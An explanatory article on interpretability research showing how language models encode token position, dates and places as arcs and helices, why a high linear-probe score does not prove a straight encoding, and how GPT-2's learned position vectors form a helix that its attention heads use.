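# Helices and curved manifolds for token position, time and place in language models

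## Straight and curved encodings, and what a linear probe measures

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The network represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Anything it has computed about the token, such as the release year of a song or the latitude of a city, must be encoded in those numbers. When researchers plot the vectors for successive years, dates or token positions, the points tend to fall on arcs, loops and helices. Yet a weighted sum fitted to the same vectors often recovers the quantity with high accuracy, as if the points lay along a straight line. The two findings are compatible, mostly for reasons of elementary geometry.

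### Vectors, principal components and probes

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. A transformer keeps one vector per token, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer takes weighted sums of the residual stream's coordinates as input. No single coordinate has a special role, because rotating the whole space and the layers' weights to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. It is therefore more useful to study directions and the shapes that sets of points form than to inspect coordinates one at a time.

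To see the shape of an encoding, researchers run the model on "1900", "1901" and so on, save the vector at the same layer each time, and treat each vector as a point. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Researchers usually start by plotting the first two or three components.

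Such plots make it easy to confuse two kinds of dimension. One number is enough to locate a bead on a corkscrew-shaped wire, but the wire itself extends through three dimensions. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, a study of networks in neuroscience, calls the number of values needed to locate the bead the intrinsic dimension, and the number of dimensions in the smallest flat space that holds the whole wire the embedding dimension. PCA measures only the embedding dimension, so four large components may reflect four quantities, or one quantity on a curve with several bends.

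In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) argue that if nearby values get nearby vectors and no two values share a vector, an interval of values, such as the years of a century, must form a curve with two ends. Under the same conditions, a cycle, such as the days of the year, must form a closed loop. That curve or loop is the quantity's representation manifold. The argument doesn't determine its curvature, which is how much it bends within the surrounding space.

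A linear probe starts from the quantity instead of the picture. Stack the vectors of $n$ examples as the rows of a matrix $A$ and put their true values in $Y$. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, who recovered dates and map coordinates from the Llama-2 models this way, used the ridge version of the probe:

$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

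The predictions are $A\hat W$. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises large weights, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. The penalty matters because a probe on an 8,192-dimensional vector has 8,192 weights per target, enough to memorise a good many training examples. For the same reason researchers score the probe on examples held out of the fitting. The usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat y)^2}{\sum (y-\bar y)^2},$$

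the share of the quantity's variance that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1. One that always guesses the mean scores 0, and on held-out data a probe can do worse than that and go negative.

When the score is high, the quantity is linearly decodable. Gurnee and Tegmark note that this does not show that the model uses the quantity. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) likewise separate whether a quantity is present, which probes provide evidence about, from whether the model uses it, which has to be tested by changing the vectors and observing the output.

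### Three properties that share the word "linear"

Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers containing the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, all but five of them from 2023 or later. The phrase's meaning varies between papers. For quantities like years and positions, at least three properties need separate names.

Linear decodability is the weakest claim about geometry. It means that some weighted sum of the coordinates predicts the value well. The survey proposes a definition of this kind, under which a feature is linearly represented at a given place in a given model, on given data, if some linear map predicts it within a stated tolerance.

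A straight encoding has to meet much stricter conditions. The points for successive values must lie along one line, at distances proportional to the differences in value, so that adding one fixed vector moves any year ten years forward, whether from 1950 to 1960 or from 1960 to 1970. On a curve, the direction of that step depends on the starting year. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, remarks that a human engineer might use a straight encoding for a token's position, setting aside one coordinate and writing 0, 1, 2 and so on into it.

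The remaining property is how features combine. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), calls a representation linear if the vectors of different features add when the features occur together, and if a feature that is more strongly present has a longer vector in the same direction. He was responding to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), which describes features that need several dimensions. He concedes that his team's earlier definition combined the claim that features add and scale with the claim that each feature has only one dimension. Under the first claim alone, a curve can count as a single feature. Each point on the curve gives a direction from the origin that represents one value of the feature, and the vector's length represents how strongly the feature is present. Olah says he is unsure the definition will last.

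The difference affects whether a representation counts as linear, even when everyone agrees on its geometry. Weekdays arranged in a circle are compatible with linearity in Olah's sense, but Lee and colleagues list the same circle among the counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis.

### A half circle that scores like a line

How far can linear decodability and a straight encoding come apart? Take a quantity $t$ with values spread evenly over $[-1, 1]$, and place each value at

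$$\left(\cos\frac{\pi t}{2},\ \sin\frac{\pi t}{2}\right).$$

The points run along the right half of the unit circle from bottom to top, so no three of them lie on a line.

Now fit a linear probe for $t$, with plenty of data, no noise and no penalty on the weights. The horizontal coordinate is the same for $t$ and $-t$, so it has no correlation with $t$ and gets a weight of zero. That leaves a multiple of the vertical coordinate. The average of $t\sin(\pi t/2)$ is $4/\pi^2$ and the average of $\sin^2(\pi t/2)$ is $1/2$, so the best multiple is $8/\pi^2$, about 0.81. The variance of $t$ is $1/3$, which gives

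$$R^2 = \frac{(4/\pi^2)^2}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13} = \frac{96}{\pi^4} \approx 0.986.$$

Most people would report that as a linear representation. But the errors vary systematically with $t$. The prediction is about 0.08 too high near $t = 0.4$ and 0.19 too low at $t = 1$, with the mirror image for negative $t$. $R^2$ averages over these errors, so they appear only as 1.4% of unexplained variance.

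The variance of the points themselves gives a different figure. It is $1/2$ along the vertical direction, which is the probe's direction, and $1/2 - 4/\pi^2$, or about 0.095, along the horizontal. So the probe's direction accounts for about 84% of the variance, and the bulge of the arc accounts for the other 16%.

The two figures differ because they are shares of different totals. $R^2$ is a share of the variance of $t$, and a score of 0.986 means that the points' position along one direction is almost a linear function of $t$. The points can vary in other directions without lowering this score, because the probe can give those directions zero weight. The 84% is a share of the variance of the points, so movement along this one direction accounts for most, but not all, of their variation.

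Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, turn the second kind of figure into a standard diagnostic. They fit a linear map in reverse, from the quantity to the vectors, and report the share of the vectors' variance that it explains. On the half circle this reverse $R^2$ is about 0.83, slightly below 84% because even the vertical coordinate is not quite proportional to $t$.

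The probe's score depends on how the values are spaced along the curve, not only on the curve's shape. If we keep the half circle but move each value $t$ to $(\sqrt{1-t^2},\ t)$, the probe's $R^2$ rises to exactly 1. Modell and colleagues use a similar arc to show that a model can keep a value on the surface of a sphere and still read it off with one weighted sum. They suggest that real curves bend further because extra bends let later layers compute more functions of the value, such as its square, by weighted sums alone.

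Bending can make a quantity easier to decode. If the spacing is even again and the curve gains a third coordinate, $\sin(3\pi t/2)$, $R^2$ rises to 0.998 however small that coordinate is, even though the curve is now further from a line than before. (With noise in the data or a ridge penalty, a very small coordinate would help less, since the probe needs a large weight to use it.) *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a general version of this result. Where the vectors hold sine and cosine waves of a coordinate, a linear probe can combine them into a truncated Fourier series of that coordinate, and the only error is the part that the missing faster waves would have supplied.

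A linear probe does worse when the curve turns back on itself. On a full circle, $(\cos \pi t, \sin \pi t)$, the best $R^2$ drops to $6/\pi^2$, about 0.61, because the vertical coordinate returns to zero at both ends of the range. A circle can still satisfy the add-and-scale definition of linearity, so meeting that definition does not guarantee that a linear probe can decode $t$ accurately either.

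A common check is whether a nonlinear probe does better than a linear one. Gurnee and Tegmark found that small neural networks barely improved on their linear probes, and took this as strong evidence that space and time are represented linearly, "or at the very least are linearly decodable". The result supports only the weaker claim of linear decodability. On the half circle, a perfect nonlinear probe would gain only 0.014, so a negligible gain is consistent with either an arc or a line.

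### How little a high score can mean

Kutluozen and colleagues simulated a much harsher case than the half circle. They spread two quantities over a square and passed them through an untrained network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly, but the reverse $R^2$ stayed near 0.2, and a plot of the vectors showed the square bent into a saddle. A rich enough set of random curved functions nearly always has some linear combination that is straight, and fitting the probe finds that combination.

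They then trained the same architecture to report the two quantities. At a width of 1,024 and with a penalty on large weights, the reverse $R^2$ reached 0.99 and the saddle flattened into a plane. Without the penalty, the reverse $R^2$ was 0.78. The ordinary $R^2$ was 1.000 in both runs, so the probe could not have distinguished them. Flatness also seems to depend on some pressure in training to make the quantity easy to read, so a language model may not produce it by default.

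A low reverse $R^2$, however, is evidence of a curve only after one has averaged out or otherwise removed the other content in the vectors. In DINOv3, a pretrained vision model, the positions of objects in a scene were decodable with an $R^2$ of 0.88, while the reverse figure was 0.18. A good part of the missing variance presumably reflects everything else in the picture rather than curvature. The same would hold for a language model, whose vector for a year in a sentence carries plenty besides the year. Kutluozen and colleagues ran their tests on vision models and suggest the probes for space and time in language models as a next application.

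### Reading a helix

A helix combines rotation in a plane with steady movement along an axis perpendicular to that plane:

$$(a\cos\omega t,\ a\sin\omega t,\ bt)$$

Here $a$ is the radius, $\omega$ the rate of turning and $b$ the rate of climb. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned vectors for token positions that have roughly this form.

A linear probe for $t$ reads the coordinate along the helix's axis. This coordinate is proportional to $t$, so without noise it gives an $R^2$ of 1 by itself. The two rotating coordinates repeat every turn, so over several turns they have almost no correlation with $t$. On a helix of one turn or less they correlate with $t$, and if the data are noisy the probe will also give them weight.

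The axis need not be the direction of greatest variance. In a helix of several whole turns whose radius is half its length, so that $a = b$ for $t$ between $-1$ and $1$, the axis accounts for about a quarter of the variance. PCA ranks the two directions of the circle first and the axis third, so a plot of the first two components shows a ring on which values from different turns overlap. The linear probe still scores 1, because it uses the axis, which the plot leaves out. Neither result alone reveals the helix, since the plot suggests a circle and the score suggests a straight line.

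A linear probe can thus reach a high $R^2$ for a token's position, a character count, a date, a year or a city's coordinates whether it is reading a line, a gentle arc or the axis of a helix. The high $R^2$ alone does not establish how much of the probe's success comes from a direction along which the model's vectors advance at a steady rate, and how much comes from a bend shallow enough for the probe to flatten. It also does not establish whether the model's own computation depends on the straight part, the bend or both.

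## The helix in GPT-2's learned position vectors

GPT-2 gets a token's position from a lookup table. The smallest version of the model accepts up to 1,024 tokens, and its table has one row for each position, numbered 0 to 1,023. Each row is a vector of 768 numbers, the same length as a token's vector. Before the first layer, the model adds row 5 to the vector of the token at position 5, row 6 to the next token's vector, and so on. The model needs some source of position information because attention, the operation that lets tokens draw on each other's vectors, ignores order, except that a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

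Researchers call the rows learned positional embeddings because training sets all 786,432 numbers. No formula ties the rows together, so row 500 could end up far from row 501. The original transformer instead used fixed position vectors, computed as sines and cosines of the position. Most current models add no position vector and use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates vectors inside attention by an angle that grows with position. GPT-2's table is an older design, but it is unusually easy to study because researchers can read the model's starting code for position directly from its weights, without running any text, and the rows contain no information about particular words.

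### Three principal components

In a 2023 post on the helix, Adam Yedidia ran PCA on GPT-2 small's position vectors. Three components account for about 90% of the variance. They would account for between 1% and 2% if the vectors were random, and a single component would account for all of it if the vectors lay on a straight line. Plotted in these three dimensions, the vectors form a helix, with early positions at one end and late positions at the other.

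Yedidia drew the same plot for nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five that Stanford researchers trained. Eight of them show a clear helix. The curve for GPT-2 XL, the largest of OpenAI's four, is only a little helix-like, and he doesn't know why. The Stanford helices are shakier, have more loops and leave more of the variance outside the three dimensions. Stanford trained on the public OpenWebText dataset and OpenAI on a private one, which may or may not explain the difference. Since eight of the nine models show a helix, it is very unlikely to be an accident of one run's random starting values.

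The rows for positions 0 and 1,023 don't fit the helix. Yedidia leaves position 0 out of his plots because it is always an outlier, and he was puzzled to find that position 1,023 is one too. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) offer plausible explanations for both in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*. They found that in GPT-2 small, the numbers in row 0 have exceptionally high variance and those in row 1,023 have very low variance. They interpret the high variance as a way to make the first token a default target for attention, and they suspect the low variance comes from a lack of training. GPT-2 learns by predicting the next token, so if its training texts stop at 1,024 tokens, there is nothing to predict after position 1,023. Earlier tokens can't attend to the last one either, so row 1,023 would get no corrections and would presumably stay near its small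 random starting values.

The helices of the OpenAI models also fray at the early end. When Yedidia dropped the first 100 positions and ran PCA on the other 924, the fraying disappeared and the three components' share of the variance rose substantially. The results for the Stanford models barely changed. A separate PCA of the first 100 positions showed that OpenAI's models space the earliest tokens further apart. Each PCA finds its own three dimensions, so this plot isn't an enlargement of one end of the helix. The early positions seem to lie partly along directions that the rest of the curve doesn't use.

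### Earlier observations that fit the same curve

Adam Scherlis had already looked at GPT-2 small's table in December 2021, while working at Redwood Research, and published his notes a year later as *An exploration of GPT-2's embedding weights*. He found that the position vectors vary mainly in a distinct cluster of the 768 coordinates and stay near zero in the rest. Each coordinate in the cluster traces a wave as the position increases, "vaguely sinusoidal" or perhaps closer to a triangle wave. Plotted against each other, pairs of coordinates looked a little like Lissajous figures, the looping curves drawn by a point that oscillates horizontally and vertically at the same time.

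Others had already noticed a periodic pattern in the cosine similarity between GPT-2's position vectors. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.) Yedidia credits Lukas Finnevden with this observation. *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (Wang and Chen, 2020) included similarity maps of GPT-2 with obvious periodic patterns three years before the helix post.

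A helix accounts for both patterns. Suppose the rows lie exactly on one, with radius $a$, turning rate $\omega$ and climbing rate $b$, and let $t$ be the position counted from the middle of the table. Each of the 768 coordinates is then a weighted sum of the helix's own three:

$$x_k(t) = \alpha_k\cos\omega t + \beta_k\sin\omega t + \gamma_k t$$

This is a sine wave on a slope. The coordinates differ in height and phase but share the same rate, so plotting one against another gives drifting loops. For two positions $s$ and $t$, the inner product (the cosine similarity before dividing by the two lengths) is

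$$p_s\cdot p_t = a^2\cos\omega(s-t) + b^2 st.$$

The first term depends only on the distance between the positions, and it rises and falls as that distance grows.

PCA tends to produce sine-like components from any smooth sequence of points, so a helix in a PCA plot might be partly an artifact of the method. These older observations help check for that, because Scherlis's single coordinates and the cosine similarities oscillate without any PCA.

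### Recovering the position by regression

Wang and Chen also trained a linear probe, fitting a linear regression from position vectors back to positions. They did this for GPT-2 and for two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in masked words from the text on both sides. To make the three models comparable, they cut GPT-2's table to 512 positions. They used five-fold cross-validation, which fits the regression on four fifths of the rows and scores it on the remaining fifth, repeating this so that each fifth is scored once.

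GPT-2's vectors gave a mean error of 1.03 positions, compared with 128 for always guessing the middle. This corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.9999 if a few large misses don't dominate the average. The mean error was 6.06 for RoBERTa and 34.14 for BERT. More flexible models, such as small neural networks, overfitted and did worse on the held-out rows than the linear regression. Wang and Chen conclude that a linear model can capture the position information.

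The claim seems right as a statement about decodability, with one reservation. Each regression had 768 weights and only about 410 training rows, so it could fit those rows exactly, and only the held-out rows provide evidence. If the held-out rows were scattered through the table, nearly every one had close neighbours on both sides among the training rows. The regression then only had to interpolate along a smooth curve, which is easier than continuing the curve past its end.

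They also tried to predict the distance between two positions from the pair of vectors. Linear regression failed, and they suggest that the relation between positions may not be completely linear. But this failure is weak evidence about the shape of the curve, because linear regression would also fail if GPT-2 had the straight encoding, with the position written into one coordinate. Reversing the order of the whole table leaves the distance $|i-j|$ unchanged but flips any weighted sum of $i$ and $j$ around its mean, so the distance and the sum are uncorrelated and the best linear prediction is a constant. More generally, a linear regression on two vectors side by side adds a score for one position to a score for the other. For randomly drawn pairs, no such sum can explain more than a fifth of the variance of distance, whatever shape the vectors form.

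Wang and Chen then tested an easier task, predicting whether the first of two positions comes after the second. This would be trivial if the vectors encoded position along a straight line. GPT-2's learned vectors gave an error rate of 1.56%, compared with 5.08% for the original transformer's fixed sines and cosines, 7.23% for RoBERTa and 19.72% for BERT.

They attribute the encoders' poor results to the training task. A model that sees both sides of a masked word can often predict it from close neighbours, and then which words are nearby matters more than where in the text the masked word is. To test this, they loaded each table into an otherwise untrained model and spread the tokens out so that consecutive tokens took every fourth row. On Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, this raised the perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 12.45 to 323.12 with BERT's table. With GPT-2's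 table, perplexity barely changed, going from 25.83 to 25.74. A helix would explain the GPT-2 result, since every fourth point of a helix traces the same helix with a larger turn per step. However, RoBERTa's perplexity rose only from 12.61 to 14.44, so the difference between encoders and models like GPT-2 doesn't fully explain the results.

### Other models with learned position vectors

In *Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure*, Wennberg and Henter (2024) ran PCA on the position vectors of twelve models from the BERT and ALBERT families (ALBERT is a lighter variant of BERT). Their results are the closest comparison for judging how much of this is specific to GPT-2. The table shows some of their figures beside Yedidia's for GPT-2.

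| Position vectors | Positions | Variance in top 3 components | Variance in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,024 | about 90% | – |
| ALBERT base (v2) | 512 | 44% | 100% |
| ALBERT xxlarge (v2) | 512 | 29% | 72% |
| BERT base (uncased) | 512 | 25% | 62% |
| Fixed sines and cosines | 512 | 28% | 52% |

All of these position vectors are low-dimensional compared with the same models' word vectors, whose top three components hold between 5% and 11% of the variance. But while a plot of three components shows nearly all of the variance in GPT-2 small's position vectors, it would miss more than half in each of the other models.

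In the ALBERT models, the first ten components all oscillate smoothly with position, and they come in pairs that behave like the sine and cosine of a single rotation. In ALBERT base (v2), the strongest frequencies are 1, 5, 15 and 49 turns over the 512 positions. The first two components trace an almost complete circle, and the other pairs go round several times. The general pattern seems to be several circular motions at different rates. GPT-2's helix would be a case in which one circle dominates and another component rises slowly enough to look like an axis.

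ALBERT's circle also has outliers at the first and last positions, though apparently for a different reason than GPT-2's. Because ALBERT's input always starts and ends with the same two special tokens, only the sum of the token vector and position vector matters there. Training can shift any amount from one vector to the other without changing that sum.

Comparisons across model families are less tidy. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, plotted cosine similarities for several families that, like GPT-2, learn a position table. All sizes of GPT-2 show strong oscillations. Among the OPT models, which learned from general text, the 350-million-parameter version resembles GPT-2, while the 125-million version and those from 1.3 billion up lose the periodic structure. In Galactica, a family trained on academic papers, the smaller models oscillate and the 6.7-billion version comes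 closer to a plain decline of similarity with distance. Size can't be the whole explanation, then, since OPT's smallest model lacks the oscillation and GPT-2's largest has it. (If XL's vectors oscillate but don't form a neat helix, its waves are probably spread over more than three components.)

Models with GPT-2's design can also develop different patterns when trained on different data. CodeParrot models, which learned from Python code, show periodic patterns of their own. In models of GPT-2's smallest size trained on neuroscience articles, Luo and Love found only a weak decline over roughly the first 450 tokens, then a dip below zero and a return. They leave open whether the oscillations help a model tell distant positions apart or are an artifact of training. They think the oscillations are unlikely to reflect the layout of sentences and paragraphs, because the peaks fall at different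 distances in different models.

The similarity between vectors for nearby positions seems more robust than the helix. Halvdansson (2025), in *What do learned positional embeddings look like?*, trained an 89-million-parameter model for two passes through TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Nearby positions got similar vectors, but individual coordinates were much rougher than sine waves. The model was small and the data simple, and longer training might have smoothed the coordinates.

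The shape of learned position vectors may also depend on whether they share their space with word meaning. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) compares an encoder that keeps position in 48 coordinates of its own with one that represents position and word meaning in the same space. In the first, two components hold 94.1% of the position vectors' variance, and both are slow waves that complete no more than about two cycles over the whole range of positions. In the second, the top two components hold 23.4% and oscillate fast. The first encoder's position vectors lie almost entirely in a plane, so they don't form a helix, which shows that even a very compact learned code needn't take GPT-2's form.

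### Where "helix" is an approximation

Even in GPT-2 small, about a tenth of the variance lies outside the three plotted dimensions. The early positions account for some of it, and further waves probably account for more. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) averaged GPT-2's residual stream over many book passages, which mostly removes the effect of the words and leaves the effect of position. They kept six components and plotted all 15 pairs, and every plot showed a clear pattern across positions. Their vectors come from the middle layers, so they are indirect evidence about the table of learned position vectors.

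Scherlis's remark about triangle waves also supports this. A triangle wave is a sine wave plus weaker sine waves at odd multiples of its frequency. The main sine wave accounts for 98.6% of the variance, so the weaker ones would hardly show in a three-dimensional plot, but they would bend the curve out of those three dimensions.

The lengths of the vectors pose a more basic difficulty. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, measured them in GPT-2 small, medium and large and found only moderate variation after the first 100 positions. This agrees with Kamoda and colleagues' finding that the variance within a row is constant at most positions. On a helix centred on the origin, however, the squared length is $a^2 + b^2t^2$, which grows towards both ends. If $a = b$ and $t$ runs from $-1$ to $1$, the vectors at the ends are 41% longer than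 in the middle. A fixed vector added to every row would hide part of the difference, and "moderate variation" allows some climb. But a curve near the surface of a sphere can't keep climbing at a steady rate with a constant radius.

Gibson suggests that a steady length might be useful because GPT-2 applies LayerNorm, which rescales every vector to a standard size, before each attention layer. If some position vectors were much longer than others, LayerNorm would shrink a word's contribution more at those positions. Keeping the position vectors at one length mostly prevents this, because token vectors and position vectors are nearly perpendicular (the highest cosine similarity he reports is 0.15). The argument is plausible, but Gibson doesn't test whether it explains why training produces such vectors.

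One curve that would reconcile the plots with the lengths replaces the helix's straight axis with part of a second, much slower circle:

$$(a\cos\omega t,\ a\sin\omega t,\ c\sin\varepsilon t,\ c\cos\varepsilon t)$$

The position vector has length $\sqrt{a^2+c^2}$ everywhere. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough that $\sin\varepsilon t$ increases throughout the table, the first three coordinates look like a helix whose climb slows towards the ends. The inner product of the vectors at positions $s$ and $t$ is $a^2\cos\omega(s-t) + c^2\cos\varepsilon(s-t)$, which depends only on the distance between the positions. Wennberg and Henter found that this property holds approximately in ALBERT base and could reproduce it from a few principal components. For GPT-2, this formula is a guess at the curve's form and not a measured fit.

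### What a linear probe would read

GPT-2's table of position vectors contains a direction along which position keeps rising, which Kamoda and colleagues found in the model's weights. In the first attention layer, part of the score a token receives is a fixed weighted sum of its position vector. In the heads they describe (heads are the parallel units that make up the layer), this sum increases with position across almost the whole table. The sum is in effect a linear probe for position that the model learned in training and uses to favor recent tokens.

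It is harder to tell whether that direction is a straight axis or an arc of a slow circle, and Wang and Chen's regression can't settle it. They ran the same regression on the original transformer's fixed sines and cosines and got an error of 0.0, even though that code consists entirely of circles, with no straight axis, and all its vectors have the same length. Its slowest circle takes about 61,000 positions to complete a turn, so 512 positions cover less than 1% of it, and that stretch is straight to within a quarter of a position.

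GPT-2's slow component must bend more than that if it comes from a circle that makes half a turn over the 1,024 positions. But a probe that combined the circle's sine and cosine would still typically be off by only about four positions over the first 512. The regression has 768 coordinates, so it could use the faster waves to remove much of the remaining error. An error of about one position is therefore compatible with both a straight axis and a slow arc.

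A linear probe does much worse when every circle in the code closes. If ALBERT's four circles made exactly 1, 5, 15 and 49 turns over the table, the three faster ones would raise the best possible $R^2$ only from the 0.61 of a single full circle to about 0.64. Real ALBERT vectors should do better, because the slowest circle doesn't quite close and a regression can use small leftover components. In such a code, the slow component that doesn't complete a full turn makes position linearly decodable, while the fast circles that dominate the pictures add precision.

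One could test whether the axis in GPT-2 is straight or an arc by fitting the probe to the three leading components alone and plotting its errors against position. The errors would show no pattern if the axis were straight, but an arc would produce systematic errors like those of the half circle.

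## How attention uses position, and what happens to the curve in later layers

Yedidia found the helix in GPT-2's positional embeddings but not the reason for it. Readers commenting on *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* suggested two explanations, one based on how attention compares tokens and the other on how the model rescales its vectors.

An attention head multiplies each token's vector by one learned matrix to get a query and by another to get a key. When the model processes the token at position $s$, the head scores every token $t$ it can see by taking the inner product of the query at $s$ and the key at $t$. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The two matrices can be merged into a single matrix $M$, so the score is $x_s^\top M x_t$. In GPT-2's first layer each $x$ is a word's vector $w$ plus a position vector $p$. Leaving rescaling aside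 for now, the score has four terms:

$$w_s^\top M w_t + w_s^\top M p_t + p_s^\top M w_t + p_s^\top M p_t$$

Only the last term involves positions alone. In *Deconstructing Positional Information*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) adopt the working hypothesis that this term depends only on the distance $s-t$. Whether the hypothesis holds depends on the shape of the position vectors and on $M$.

### Looking back k tokens

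Many patterns in text, such as common phrases, depend on how far apart tokens are and not on where in the text they occur. It would therefore help a head to be able to look back $k$ tokens from any position using the same $M$. A helix makes this easy. Moving $k$ positions along $(a\cos\omega t,\ a\sin\omega t,\ bt)$ always means rotating by the angle $\omega k$ and climbing by $bk$, whatever the starting point. If $M$ rotates the circular part by $\omega k$ and ignores the axis, the score is

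$$p_s^\top M p_t = a^2\cos\omega(s-t-k).$$

This depends only on distance and peaks at $t = s-k$. It also peaks one full turn further back, so a head that needs a single target has to combine circles with different rates. If $M$ rotates and scales each circle separately, the score is a sum of cosines of the distance:

$$\sum_j c_j a_j^2\cos\big(\omega_j(s-t)-\phi_j\big)$$

The original transformer's fixed sines and cosines have this property exactly. *CAPE* (2021) shows that the same matrix moves every position's vector $m$ places along. *Position Information in Transformers* (2021), a survey, notes that the plain dot product of two such vectors depends only on the distance between their positions. It therefore gives a token three places ahead the same score as one three places behind, a symmetry that the angles $\phi_j$ remove.

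A straight line also has a uniform step, and when someone in the comments asked why a helix would be better, the reply admitted to having no tight answer. The algebra gives one. Queries and keys can include constants, so if position $t$ sits at $t$ times a fixed vector, the position part of the score is

$$\alpha st + \beta s + \gamma t + \delta.$$

For a given $s$, this is a linear function of $t$. Unless it is flat, its maximum is at the first or last token the head can attend to, so no choice of weights moves the peak to five tokens back. The head can still favor recent tokens. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax, so $\gamma t$ has the same effect as $-\gamma(s-t)$, a fixed penalty per token of distance. The weighted sum that Kamoda and colleagues found in GPT-2's first layer rises with position, so it favors recent tokens in this way.

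So looking back a fixed number of tokens requires a curve that bends, but it needn't be a helix. On the parabola $(t, t^2)$, a head could use $-(s-k-t)^2$ as its score, since expanding the square gives only products of terms in $s$ and terms in $t$. *How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally* describes a mechanism that GPT-2 appears to use to measure the distance between two occurrences of the same token. Its toy version uses points on a smooth curve, which doesn't have to be a helix.

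### Why a long line is costly

The second suggestion is that LayerNorm's rescaling of every vector before attention keeps the curve compact. Suppose word vectors have length 1, and position vectors lie along a perpendicular line, with position $t$ at length $t/100$. After rescaling to length 1, the position coordinate is

$$\frac{t/100}{\sqrt{1+(t/100)^2}}.$$

It rises from 0 to 0.71 over the first hundred positions, but by only 0.001 between positions 900 and 1,000. By then the word's share of the vector has shrunk to a tenth its original size. Where the words share a common component, the heads would effectively receive a quarter circle with most positions crowded at one end.

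A shorter line avoids the crowding but puts neighbouring positions very close together. Curling the line up keeps the vectors short and the neighbours further apart. A circle that takes 200 positions to go round moves about 16 times as far per token as a line of 1,024 positions stretched across the circle's diameter. But a closed circle gives the same vector to positions a full turn apart, so a long table needs at least one more dimension to separate the turns. One commenter describes this change from a circle for short texts to a curve that stretches into another dimension for long ones. The near-constant vector lengths that Gibson measured in GPT-2 fit this account.

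Both arguments began as conjectures, and the commenters didn't train any models to test them. *Absolute Position Embedding Learns Sinusoid-like Waves for Attention Based on Relative Position* (Yamamoto and Matsuzaki, 2023) now provides direct evidence for the part about rotation. It found that the wave-like components of learned position vectors reach the queries and keys, and that heads concentrate attention on nearby tokens by shifting the phases of the waves. So trained heads use the waves as the formula suggests, though this doesn't show that the waves arose because heads needed them.

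A helix also appears in a much smaller model. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* plots one for a network without MLPs, the layers that process each token separately, so a helix doesn't require MLPs. To test the LayerNorm argument, one could train matched models with and without LayerNorm and compare their position tables.

### Previous-token heads and a blurred table

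GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Some are previous-token heads, which attend mainly to the token just before the current one, and later heads rely on them to copy repeated text. They look like the simplest case of looking back $k$ tokens, with $k=1$. One would expect such a head to take the current row of the position table, compute the previous row and attend to the token there.

In a follow-up post in August 2023, Yedidia tested this by averaging the table's rows in groups of 5, 10 or 20, so that every position in a group had the same vector. GPT-2's output hardly changed, and performance began to break down only with groups of about 50 to 100. With groups of 10, the main previous-token heads still attended to the previous token. Nine out of ten tokens then had the same position vector as the token before them, so the heads couldn't have been identifying the previous token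 by its row in the table.

Yedidia traced the missing information to the mask, which hides later tokens from the current one. Several early heads attend roughly evenly to everything before the current token, so their output is something like a running average. It shifts a little with each new token, even where the table of position vectors is flat. To test this, he left the table intact but stopped every fifth position from attending to the one before it in the first four layers. This disrupted a previous-token head in layer 4 (counting from 0).

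To see what the early layers write, he also fed GPT-2 a single token repeated 1,024 times, saved the vectors at a later layer and subtracted their mean, which leaves mostly information about position. The choice of token made almost no difference. At layer 2 the vectors again form a helix, in nearly the same three-dimensional space as the position table's helix (the angles between the two spaces are 8, 9 and 10 degrees). But it is a different helix, with positions at different points in that space, so a linear probe fitted to the position table could misread position at layer 2.

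The early previous-token heads depend on this second helix. When Yedidia averaged it in groups of ten just before one of the layer-2 heads, the head's attention pattern broke down. However, the head doesn't aim at the previous token's point on the curve. That would be fragile, because a cosine is flat at its peak. On a circle of 200 positions per turn, the tokens next to the target would score only 0.05% lower.

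The head's query instead points along the tangent to the helix, so scores rise steadily through the current position, and the difference between neighbours is about 64 times as large. In the look-back formula, the peak is now a quarter turn ahead, among future tokens that the mask hides. The current token would then have the highest visible score, but the head also lowers the score of any token that matches the current one, so the previous token has the highest score. When the same word occurs twice in a row, the head lowers the previous token's score too, which explains why repeated words disrupt the pattern.

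The sharpest previous-token head, in layer 4, gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens combined. Blurring the helix just before this head caused little damage. Yedidia concludes that the head mostly combines signals that the earlier, messier heads already wrote.

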